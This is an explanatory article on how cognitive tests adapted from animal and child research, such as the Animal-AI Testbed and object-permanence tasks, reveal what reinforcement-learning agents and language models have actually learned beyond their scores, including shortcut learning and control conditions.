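# Cognitive tests and internal probes of reinforcement-learning agents: what they show about what an agent learned

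## What can a high score leave unknown about an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it sometimes receives a number, called the reward, which its designers have tied to what they want done. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that tend to lead to reward become more likely. Such agents have beaten top human players at Go, and by 2020 they had passed human scores on every game in the standard set of Atari video games.

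Researchers usually report an agent's performance as a score, such as points, levels cleared or the share of attempts that end in reward. A score measures how much reward an agent collected, but agents that have learned many different things can get the same score. Two lines of research try to find out what an agent has learned. One tests agents with behavioural experiments adapted from work with animals and young children. The other examines an agent's internal activity for information about its surroundings, plans and goals.

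### An agent in an arena

A simple test might place an agent in a small, fenced square arena. The agent is a ball that can roll forward or back and turn left or right. A camera on its front supplies a grid of coloured pixels at every step. Somewhere in the arena is a green sphere that stands for food. Touching it earns a reward and ends the attempt, called an episode. Each step slightly lowers the score. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) built an arena much like this one for tests borrowed from animal research, described in *The Animal-AI Environment*.

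At each step, the agent's neural network takes in the pixels and outputs a probability for each possible move. This mapping from observations to actions is the agent's policy. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a single-number prediction of how much reward is still to come if the agent keeps following this policy. Distant reward usually counts for less. With a discount factor γ, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step. At γ = 0.997, food a hundred steps away counts about 74% as much as food within reach.

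The camera shows only what is in front of the agent. Once the food has rolled behind an opaque wall, the current image is no longer enough to locate it, and two arenas that look identical at that moment may require opposite turns. Researchers call this partial observability. Designers often address it by giving the network a recurrent memory, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and carries to the next, so an image from ten steps ago can still affect the present move. But the agent is rewarded for reaching food, not for remembering where it is, so the memory may end up holding the food's position, the width of the widest wall, or nothing useful.

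Two training algorithms recur throughout this research. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the one known as PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays for a while. The algorithm then compares how things went after each action with what the value estimate had predicted, and the difference is that action's advantage, A. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, the others less so, but only by a limited amount per round. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

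min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. So if an action with a probability of 30% turned out well, the algorithm gains nothing further by pushing that probability past 36%. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. Apart from the value estimate, nothing in PPO trains the network to predict what will happen in the arena.

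Dreamer-v3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), learns from past experience to predict what each action would lead to. The component that does this is a learned simulator, known in this paper and many others as a world model. It predicts in a compact internal code, not in pixels, and it also predicts the reward and whether the episode will go on. The policy then learns from 16-step sequences that the simulator generates, instead of from the arena itself. With one fixed configuration, Dreamer-v3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. When the agent acts, it draws a move from its policy and does not run the simulator ahead to compare options.

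Designers rarely train either kind of agent in one fixed arena, because the agent could memorise a route. Instead they use procedural generation, in which a generator draws a new arena for every episode and places walls and food at random within set limits. This makes memorising useless, but it also makes it harder to know what the agent learned. An observer can inspect every situation an agent has met in a single arena, but nobody looks through the millions of arenas a generator produces, and the agent can exploit any regularity in them, intended or not. The usual check, testing the agent on new arenas from the same generator, does not rule this out because those arenas contain the same regularities. Beyret and colleagues note that an agent that trains on many mazes and then solves unseen ones from the same distribution has not necessarily learned a skill that carries over to other types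 of maze.

### Two agents with the same score

In an invented example, a test gives the agent a clue that nobody intended. A generator sets up several opaque walls and lets the food roll behind one of them in full view of the agent, which has time to look behind only one wall. The generator then discards any arena in which part of the food still shows. Wide walls hide the food completely more often than narrow ones do, so the food is behind the widest wall in nine out of ten of the remaining arenas.

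Suppose we train two agents. The tracking agent follows the food with its camera, remembers the food's position and heads for the correct wall, but it steers badly around corners and runs out of time in one episode in ten. The wall-searching agent steers well but ignores the food and always goes behind the widest wall. Both score 90%, and both score about 90% again on a thousand new arenas from the generator. But if someone builds arenas by hand in which the food always rolls behind a narrower wall, the tracking agent still scores about 90% and the wall-searching agent scores zero.

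Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an ability that an agent has, from performance, which is what the agent does on a given occasion. Performance can fall short of an agent's ability or resemble an ability that it lacks. The wall-searching agent scored 90% without the competence that its designers had in mind. It used a shortcut, a rule that earns reward in the conditions tested without the ability that the test is meant to measure. The hand-built arenas are held-out tasks, meaning test tasks that the agent did not meet in training. Strictly, the thousand fresh arenas are held-out tasks too, so success on held-out tasks does not by itself show competence. To rule out a shortcut, the tasks must also break the regularity that it would use.

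The same thing happens in very simple networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with that arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. It seems harsh to call the network's rule a mistake, because nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the property that counted. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on similar pictures can distinguish the rules based on location, shape and pixel count.

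Reinforcement-learning agents trained on the Atari game Pong are a real counterpart to the wall-searching agent. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good stand-in for the ball's height. Earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. Maps of the image regions that influence the agent's choices did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, but changing the game did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large set of altered Atari games, including a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This version is no harder for a player who watches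 the ball.

They then used 15 games with one change each, mostly simplifications, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars have stopped. Around 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. People improved on 13 of the 15. The most robust of the pixel-based agents, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, though its average over a wider set of variations stayed above the human benchmark.

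Added difficulty is a poor explanation for the drops in score, since people found most of the altered games easier. Unfamiliarity is a better one. An agent that has only seen moving cars might fail when it sees parked ones for reasons that have little to do with a shortcut. But Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, while many gameplay changes still hurt their performance badly, so strange-looking images cannot fully explain the drops. Still, a drop in score only establishes that what the agent learned does not extend to the new version. Pong is the clearer case because the alteration targets one suspected rule and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

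An agent can also have an ability and fail the test for it. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction between competence and performance to Noam Chomsky's linguistics, where it explains why fluent speakers stumble over long sentences whose grammar they know. Firestone also gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if it surprised them. The toy-dropping may come from poor motor control. Accommodating such limits does not always reveal a hidden ability. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely lack the vocal tract for speech taught sign language to one chimpanzee, which learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

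In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction to machines, with language models in mind. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions, which does not require the machine to "know" anything in the human sense. They add that an unfamiliar method does not make a system less competent. A network that adds numbers by a general procedure unlike the human one is competent at addition, whereas one that looks up memorised sums is not, because it cannot handle a new sum. By that standard, the tracking agent needs a method that works wherever the food rolls, even if it does not picture the food as a person would.

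### Clever Hans and the control condition

Students of animal behaviour ran into this problem more than a century ago. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose account of the case appeared in English as *Clever Hans* (1911), started from two possibilities described in The Hinternet's *Horse Sense*. Either the horse was truly clever or he was reading signals from his questioners. Pfungst varied whether Hans could see the person asking. He also had von Osten whisper one number in the horse's ear and whispered another himself, so that nobody except Hans could know the sum. Hans answered correctly in 3 of 31 trials, Pfungst reports in a passage reprinted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). The horse had been skilfully reading small, involuntary changes in people's bearing,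 which von Osten did not know he was making, rather than doing arithmetic.

Pfungst repeated each whispered trial immediately, this time with the sum known to the people present. The repeat kept the whispering and tapping but removed the need for arithmetic, since Hans could now get the answer from his audience. Without it, a believer could have blamed Hans's failures in the original trials on tiredness or a confusing procedure. The repeat is an example of a control condition, a version of a test that keeps its layout and movements but removes the need for the ability in question.

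Cases like this one explain the appeal of Morgan's canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would fairly account for it. Geirhos and colleagues propose a version for machine learning, under which nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result well enough. Many philosophers criticise the canon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes their objections. It is often unclear which of two processes is "higher", and always preferring the lower one can lead to the opposite error of denying abilities that an animal has. On one reading, Morgan based the canon on evolution rather than simplicity, reasoning that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer in nature.

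That reason does not apply to neural networks, which did not evolve, but a roughly similar one does. The usual training methods favour simple functions, as Geirhos and colleagues note, and a shortcut is often simpler than the ability it replaces. This is a good reason to look for shortcuts first, but an experiment is needed to show that a particular agent uses one.

Comparative cognition, the study of mental abilities across species, has an established way of designing such experiments, which Beyret and colleagues summarise as three requirements. The animal must already have the basic functions that the task calls for, such as moving about and wanting the reward. Success must depend on the ability under study. The experimenter must remove or control every other cue, such as smells. For example, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell subtly different colours apart in a maze,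 until researchers controlled for the odour of the paint.

In practice, researchers list rival explanations and look for a situation where they predict different behaviour. Scrub jays, which store food for later, often move it to a new place if another bird was present when they hid it. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina give three possible explanations in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. The jay may reason that the onlooker remembers the spot and means to steal the food. It may have learned that theft tends to follow when another bird is present. Or the other bird's presence may cause stress, which makes the jay re-hide food more often; a simulated bird built on that idea behaved like real birds in the laboratory. Testing jays with an onlooker that cannot see the hiding place would help to distinguish these explanations. A jay that re-hides food because of stress should still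 do so, but one that takes account of what the other bird saw should leave the food where it is. If the jay did leave it, a sceptic could still argue that it had learned to associate theft with onlookers that have a clear view.

The same reasoning applies in the arena. Suppose the tracking agent is put in a new layout, with walls so close together that it can barely fit between them, and finds the food in only 40% of episodes. One explanation is that it loses track of the food once it can't see it. To check, the experimenter replaces the opaque walls with transparent ones of the same size and rolls the food along the same path. If the score stays at 40%, memory is probably not the problem, because the food was in view throughout, and the agent may instead have trouble steering. If the score rises to 95%, hiding the food had lowered it. Both conclusions assume that the agent can cope with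 transparent walls, which it may never have encountered.

Each control addresses an explanation that somebody has thought of. An agent that always heads for the last place where it saw green pixels would pass the narrow-wall test, and it is debatable whether that counts as keeping track of the food. Researchers therefore also look at the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing an input. They train a simple model, called a probe, to predict a fact such as the food's position from those numbers. If the probe succeeds while the food is out of sight, the activations carry information about where the food is, but further checks are needed to establish that the agent uses that information.

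## How are animal experiments turned into tests for agents, and how have agents scored?

Beyret and colleagues built the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena for tests from animal research. It comes with a large battery of behavioural tasks designed together to tell several abilities apart. Competition entries, children and language models have all attempted tasks from the battery.

### From the laboratory to the arena

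The arena measures 40 by 40 units, and the agent is a ball one unit across. A text file lists every other object in the arena with its position, size, rotation and colour, and a game engine simulates gravity, friction and collisions.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, list all the objects in the environment. Walls, tunnels and ramps are fixed, and the walls and tunnels can be opaque or transparent. Boxes and blocks slide when the agent pushes them, and some blocks are shaped like a U, an L or a J, which makes them useful for moving other objects. Food is either a green sphere, which ends the episode, or a yellow one, which adds reward and lets the episode continue. Red spheres and red zones on the floor end the episode with a penalty, while orange zones drain reward faster than usual. The 2025 version adds buttons, food dispensers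 and signs.

The agent's camera image can be from 4 to 512 pixels on a side. Researchers can replace it with "rays", lines that fan out in front of the agent and give the type and distance of whatever they hit. At each step the agent can roll forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn 6 degrees left, 6 degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. Turning to face the opposite way takes 30 steps.

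Laboratories often withhold food from animals before an experiment so that the animals will want it. In the arena, a penalty for each step has a similar purpose. If an episode can last t steps, the penalty is 1/t per step. With a limit of 250 steps and a green sphere worth 1, an agent that reaches the sphere at step 100 finishes with 1 − 100/250 = 0.6, and one that never reaches it finishes with −1. Each test also has a pass mark, a reward above which the agent passes. The designers usually set it so that an agent passes if it collects all the food it can within the time limit. In this example a mark just below zero would work, because even an agent that reached the sphere on the last step would finish with 0.

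Some laboratory procedures had to be replaced in the simulation. An experimenter can stop a trial as soon as an animal has made a choice, but no one intervenes during a simulated trial. The designers instead start the agent on a raised blue platform that it can roll off but cannot climb back onto, so it commits to a side when it leaves the platform.

### The ten levels of the Testbed

Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, used these parts to build 300 tasks, most of them adapted from published animal experiments. Each task has three variants that differ slightly, for example in starting position, making 900 configurations in total. The original paper sorted the tasks into 12 categories by type of experiment, while later papers use ten levels of 30 tasks each.

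| Level | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | Collect ten yellow spheres without touching ten red ones |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better option | Wait for two yellow spheres to roll down before taking the green one |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get round or over fixed objects | Go round a transparent wall with food in view behind it |
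| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching a penalty | Use a bridge to get past a red zone |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where food must be or how to bring it down | Look behind the only wall that could be hiding the food |
| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier tasks that look different | Reach food among oddly coloured walls and floors |
| 7. Internal modelling | Solve earlier tasks during blackouts | Steer round a red zone while the camera image cuts out |
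| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has gone out of sight | Fetch two spheres that rolled behind walls |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose the larger amount | Take six spheres rather than three |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks as tools | Move a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a red zone |

Level 1 matters because a newly built agent may lack the basic functions that researchers can count on in an animal. If an agent cannot reach a sphere in an empty arena, researchers cannot conclude anything about its memory from its failure at level 8. Levels 6 and 7 come from machine learning rather than animal research. They mostly repeat earlier tasks with new colours or with the lights off, so researchers can compare an agent's scores on the changed and original tasks.

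### A maze and a trap

A radial-arm maze has corridors that spread from a centre like the spokes of a wheel, with food at the end of each. Animal researchers often hide the food and mask its smell. An animal gains nothing by returning to an arm it has emptied, so it does best if it remembers where it has been.

In one Testbed version, the agent starts at the centre of eight arms, each with a yellow sphere at the end. To pass, it has to collect every sphere before time runs out. An agent that chose an arm at random each time would need about 22 visits on average (8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)) to collect them all, compared with eight for an agent that never repeated an arm. A tight time limit therefore makes the test hard to pass by luck.

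It does not exclude a simple routine, such as always taking the next arm on the right, which takes an agent to all eight arms while it remembers only the one it has just left. Crosby and colleagues cite a study of two shore-dwelling fish species that solve radial mazes partly by spatial memory and partly by this sort of "algorithmic" behaviour. Spinning the agent round between visits could disrupt the routine, but the Testbed doesn't allow this because nothing outside the agent can intervene once an episode starts.

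The maze is easier still if the spheres are visible from the centre, because eaten food disappears and the agent can head for any sphere it sees. Some of the Testbed's mazes do seem to be solvable by very simple methods. Crosby and colleagues wrote a short program that compares the colours in the left and right halves of the image, then steers towards food and away from penalties. It passed 4 of the 54 radial mazes (7.4%), while the best competition entry passed 51.9%. Most of the mazes therefore required more than this simple method, but a pass on one maze is weak evidence of spatial memory.

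The trap-tube task comes from research on apes and other animals. In the original, food sits inside a tube with a trap in its floor, and the animal gets the food only by moving it away from the trap. In one Testbed version, a green sphere lies near a red zone and the agent can push either of two blocks. Only the right-hand block would knock the sphere into the red zone, so the agent has to see how the objects are arranged, choose the left-hand block, line itself up, push, and then collect the sphere.

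With only two blocks, an agent that can push but chooses at random should pass about half the time. An agent that chooses based on which block is closer to the red zone might do better without predicting where the sphere will go. To control for simple rules like this, researchers who test animals make the trap harmless, for instance by turning the tube so that the trap is on top, and see whether the animal still avoids it. But Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) note in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that adult humans sometimes keep avoiding the harmless trap even though they know that things do not fall upwards. Avoiding it therefore does not prove that an animal or agent fails to understand how the trap works.

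A failure is also hard to interpret. No competition entry passed more than 9.5% of the Testbed's 126 tool-use configurations, the category that includes the trap tubes. Choosing at random between two blocks would give a far higher pass rate. Most agents probably could not manoeuvre a block, so they never got to choose between them.

### The 2019 competition

Crosby and colleagues first used the Testbed in a public contest, the Animal-AI Olympics. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They received the arena and all its objects and could build any training arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret. When a team submitted an agent to the private server, it got back only the number of tests the agent had passed.

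The organisers revealed the objects used in the tests but hid the tests themselves. They revealed the objects because an agent that has never encountered a ramp may fail a ramp test from unfamiliarity alone, whereas animals come to the laboratory with plenty of experience of solid things that roll and fall. They hid the tests because an agent trained on them could learn a sequence of moves for each one. Comparative psychologists guard against the same problem by recording only an animal's first encounter with an apparatus.

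Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr, which used PPO and a recurrent memory. Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, watched how the agent behaved on a home-made test set, and then adjusted the arenas, the algorithm or the reward before training again. One adjustment, a small bonus for upward or downward speed, made the agent seek out ramps. This is useful when food is on top of a ramp, but Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues later watched Trrrrr circling on a large ramp in a test where the food had dropped into a hole.

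The simple colour-following program is a helpful yardstick for the entries' scores, since it shows how far a shortcut can get. Crosby and colleagues averaged the results of the entries that beat it overall:

| Category | Colour-following program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Numerosity | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
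| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Detours | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Spatial elimination | 0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The entries scored highest in the mazes, but a program that heads straight for food did almost as well there. Their 17.5% on detours is arguably more impressive, because the agent must first move away from the food or around an obstacle, and the program never passed a detour test.

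The average entry did worse than the program in the support and gravity tasks. Many agents failed to respond to food in the top half of the image, presumably because they had trained with food on the ground. They may never have reached the point where understanding gravity would have helped.

### Fifty-two children and thirty agents

Researchers still didn't know how hard the tests were for people. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues randomly picked four browser-compatible tasks from each level and used one variant of each. Children aged 6 to 10 played these 40 tasks at home with the arrow keys, after watching a two-minute video and playing as many practice rounds as they wanted.

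Of the 59 children who finished, the researchers kept 52. They dropped the seven who had failed two of the four level 1 tasks, partly because a browser crash might have been to blame. They applied the same rule to the 54 competition agents with results on all 40 tasks, and 30 remained. The rule removed nearly half the agents but only about one child in eight, which makes the agents look better than they are.

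The time limit favoured the children. In a pilot, five adults could not finish several tasks in the time the agents had, apparently because they were still learning the controls and the physics, so the children got twice as long. If each step reduced the score by 1/t as usual, where t is the time limit in steps, the longer limit also halved the penalty per step. Reaching a sphere worth 1 at step 100 would score 0.6 under a limit of 250 steps and 0.8 under a limit of 500.

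The researchers put the tasks on one scale by converting each result into an accuracy, the share of the available points that a player earned. The median accuracy was 0.63 for the children and 0.35 for the agents. Each age group beat the agents, and the age groups did not differ significantly from one another in the main analysis. Children and agents did about equally well on levels 1 and 2, but the children did significantly better on the other eight levels. The children had the extra time on the first two levels as well, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, but no agent reached the average pass mark on levels 3, 6, 8, 9 or 10.

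Level 6 gave the clearest sign of shortcuts. In one of its tasks, the agent only has to reach a piece of food, but the arena's walls, floor and ceiling have unusual colours. These colours shouldn't matter to an agent that has learned to look for food and move to it. Yet the 30 agents did much worse on this task than on the matching level 1 task, and the difference was very consistent across them (t = 24.2).

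The researchers drew a similar conclusion from two tasks with a Y-shaped fence, in which the agent and the food swap places. The agents did significantly worse on one of them than on a related level 3 task (p = 0.03), but not on the other (p = 0.054). Those two results are almost the same, and the paper doesn't directly compare the two fence tasks. The swap may also make the task harder, since an agent that starts inside the fence has to back out of it, and the average child also found that version harder. The colour result is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the position result.

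Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, had overall scores within 0.2% of each other on the 40 tasks, and both did better than only about a fifth of the children. On one level 3 task, both agents drove into a transparent wall with food behind it and kept pushing. The 40 tasks also included two tests of delayed gratification, one of them with blackouts. Ironbar did well on the ordinary version and Trrrrr did poorly, but on the blackout version Trrrrr did well and ironbar did poorly. With only one of these tests, it might have seemed that one agent could wait for a better reward and the other could not, but the reversal suggests that something about each layout mattered more. Other researchers have since used patterns like these to estimate the entrants' separate abilities.

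The children's results also show that a virtual test can miss an ability the player has. The children did badly on two tasks that involve dragging food out of a red zone with a hook-shaped block, although human babies can solve a comparable problem, pulling in an object with a string, at about 42 weeks. In the game, the hook is too large to see all at once, and there is no action for pulling. The children's results fell into two loose groups that matched their experience with joystick games, not their age. A 10-year-old who fails at level 10 still has the ability that babies have, but their performance in the game falls short of their competence. Some of the agents' failures may have a similar cause.

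There are other reasons for caution. Nobody supervised the children, so a parent or an older sibling may have helped. The children could also learn from one task to the next, which the agents could not. The researchers knew little about how most of the agents had been trained, so the results apply to these entries and not to reinforcement learning in general.

### What happened when standard agents trained on the tests

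After the competition, the organisers published all 900 configurations. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues then trained two standard agents, PPO and Dreamer-v3 (which has a learned simulator), on 300 of them, one variant of each task. Both agents started with the 30 arenas from level 1, and the researchers added the next level every two million steps. The agents then trained on all 300 for a final five million steps, bringing the total to 25 million. Finally, the researchers tested each agent on all 900 configurations, including the 300 it had trained on.

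In the 2019 ranking, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th of 64 and PPO 61st. An agent that moves at random would have come 60th. A hand-coded agent that follows simple rules and sees with rays instead of a camera would have come 27th.

The researchers also compared the odds of passing (passes divided by failures), adjusted for the difficulty of each level. Dreamer-v3's odds were about 6.5 times those of the random agent, Trrrrr's and ironbar's about 22 times, and the children's about 47 times. PPO's odds were statistically indistinguishable from the random agent's.

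Trrrrr and ironbar took the first two places with customised versions of PPO, so the 61st place of another PPO agent does not show that the algorithm is poor. Trrrrr's lead over the two new agents is hard to interpret because it trained for 70 million steps, nearly three times as long as they did. But training length cannot fully explain the gap, since ironbar trained for only 20 million steps, fewer than either new agent. Both competition agents also had sharper images (84 by 84 pixels instead of 64 by 64) and training arenas that their developers had designed for the purpose.

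The order of training may also have mattered. Each stage kept all the earlier levels, so the agents got far more practice on the early ones. If every arena took up an equal share of each stage, level 1 got about 6.4 million steps and level 10 only 0.7 million, or about 23,000 per arena. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues say that more training or a better curriculum could raise the scores.

Dreamer-v3 and PPO had a large advantage over the competition entrants because they had practised a version of every task. A third of the Testbed was their training set and the rest closely resembled it, whereas the entrants were tested on held-out tasks. Dreamer-v3's score therefore doesn't measure how well it handles new problems, and its 25th place probably overstates how it would have done under the competition's rules. PPO's result is even less informative about generalisation, because PPO failed to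 learn the tasks it had practised.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the agent had to press a button and then fetch the food that appeared. PPO never learned to press the button over two million steps. When the researchers started it right in front of the button and moved its starting point back in stages, it solved some cases but still did no better than chance overall. Dreamer-v3 learned the task with or without this help. PPO learned to gather food lying in the open, so it may have struggled mainly when reward depended on an action it rarely took by accident.

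### Seeing and steering

An agent that sees poorly can appear to reason poorly. *Psychlab*, a virtual psychology laboratory that Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built at DeepMind, shows how to measure an agent's eyesight. The agent stands in front of a simulated computer monitor and answers by turning its gaze towards part of the screen, so researchers can give it standard experiments from human visual psychology, such as finding a target among distractors or following several moving objects. Agents learn each test by trial and error, as laboratory monkeys do, so Psychlab measures what they can learn to do rather than how they handle a problem the first time they see it.

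Researchers tested an agent called UNREAL on the Landolt C, a ring with a gap that appears at different sizes. The agent has to say which way the gap faces. The test gets harder when the agent answers at least 75% of the harder trials correctly, and easier when it gets fewer than half right. A person with a sharper screen did better than UNREAL, as expected, but the person also did better at UNREAL's normal resolution of 84 by 84 pixels. The only person tested was one of the paper's authors, but one person is enough to show that the images contained detail UNREAL failed to use. The researchers suspect that the network discards this detail as it condenses the image from layer to layer.

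UNREAL also learned to point at large targets faster than at small ones. When a small target was worth 2 points and a larger decoy was worth 1, it tended to choose the decoy. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that it could not tell which reward was better. Leibo and colleagues then gave it a crude version of the human fovea, the part of the eye that sees most sharply. They rendered the scene at 168 by 168 pixels and reduced it to 84 by 84, keeping more pixels near the centre. The agent's score improved on all eight levels of a laser-tag game unrelated to the psychology tests.

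Trouble with steering can also hide an ability. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) control the Animal-AI agent. Each model attempted the same 40 tasks as the children, three times each. At every turn, the model received an image and could write out its reasoning before writing a short script, such as one to turn 90 degrees and go forward 10 units.

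The models completed some tasks on levels 1 and 2 and had scattered successes on levels 5, 6 and 8. They did not beat the top ten competition agents on any level, and the children did better than the models throughout. On the first three levels, the researchers tried giving the models an example of a solved level, but this made no consistent difference.

These scores probably understate what the models could work out about the arena. A child or a competition agent could correct its course at every step, but a language model got no new view until its script had finished. A model that turned 180 degrees could therefore pass food on its right without seeing it. The models often lined up almost correctly and just missed; an error of 3 degrees over 20 units puts the agent off by about its own width. To save money, the researchers also stopped each episode after 30 scripts, a severe limit in arenas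 with a lot of food. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the problem some tasks were meant to pose. General-purpose models have since advanced quickly on interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3, so these scores do not describe current AI.

*Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) makes steering harder still by replacing the ball with a more realistic body, a four-legged creature with eight joints. It keeps the ten levels and adds two, an easier one for learning to walk to food and one for crossing rough ground. A generator randomises every test and can set it to one of several difficulty levels. The paper reports no agent scores. Any future scores will need careful interpretation, because an agent could fall over on its way to the food even if it knew where the food was.

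The opposite approach is to remove the physical demands. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) adapts ideas from the Wechsler intelligence tests for children to web pages that an AI agent operates through a browser. In a block-arranging task, the agent picks numbered labels instead of clicking on exact spots, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect faulty reasoning than poor aim.

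Researchers can also look beyond the score at how the agent behaved during the test. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) present ForageWorld, where agents with a recurrent memory must explore generated landscapes, remember patches of food and survive. Using methods from neuroscience, they found that the agents explored in an organised way and remembered food patches, much as foraging insects and rodents do.

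In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments into text, with the maze drawn in keyboard characters. The instructions did not state each task's goal, so a language model had to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. The best of the smaller, openly available models reached 68.0%. The rodent figure is approximate because Bugaud derived it from published experiments that used different procedures. The models' averages are somewhat inflated because they count only the best of three ways of drawing each maze.

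CheeseBench includes a radial-arm maze with eight arms and food in four of them. The smaller models succeeded at most 10% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with 70% for rodents. But the model could write itself a note of up to 500 characters at every turn, enough to list the arms it had visited, while a mouse has to remember them. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as results for a model and its interface together. For one of the smaller models, changing only the interface, such as how many past turns it could see or how many moves it chose at once, shifted the success rate between 20% and 57%.

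## Do the agents know that a hidden object still exists?

Level 8 of the Testbed tests for object permanence, which means treating objects as still existing when they cannot be perceived. None of the 30 agents compared with children reached the average pass mark on that level. But the comparison used only four level 8 tasks, none paired with a control condition, so the agents may have failed for reasons unrelated to hidden objects. A larger battery, built only to test object permanence, is better at distinguishing a lack of object permanence from other causes of failure. Its tasks come from a century of work with infants and animals.

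### Searching, staring and following

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid things from infants to see whether they would search for them. The younger ones did not, and Piaget concluded that object permanence develops only at 8 or 9 months. Even then, an infant who has found a toy several times under cloth A will often look under A again after watching someone put the toy under cloth B. In a harder task, called invisible displacement, an adult closes a hand round the toy, passes the hand under two cloths and brings it out empty. From around 18 months, children search under one cloth and then the other.

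Other researchers have replicated these findings many times, but most now doubt Piaget's explanation. An infant who knows the toy is there may still fail to search correctly, because searching requires planning a reach, carrying it out and resisting the urge to reach for the old place. Psychologists therefore looked for a test that needs no reaching. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants watch two similar scenes, one possible and one impossible, and researchers measure how long they look at each. At 2.5 months, infants already look longer when an object disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them, as Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) recount in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*.

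Researchers usually interpret the longer look as surprise, but an infant may just find one scene more appealing. To reduce this problem, experimenters first show similar scenes until the infant is used to them. According to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), this only partly works.

Newly hatched chicks can walk, so researchers can test how they respond to hidden objects within days of birth. A chick imprints on the first conspicuous moving thing it sees and then tries to stay close to it. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, made the imprinted object disappear and gave each chick a choice of two screens that differed in slant, height or width. The chicks consistently went to the screen that could have been hiding the object, even if they had never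 been able to touch it. Chicks had more trouble in experiments described in the review *Thinking chickens*, where they had to work out where a ball had come to rest from the direction it was moving when it went out of sight.

### Three tasks and two shortcuts

The battery for agents is called O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), a pun on Piaget's name. In its tasks, the agent has to find food in the Animal-AI arena. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three families of these tasks.

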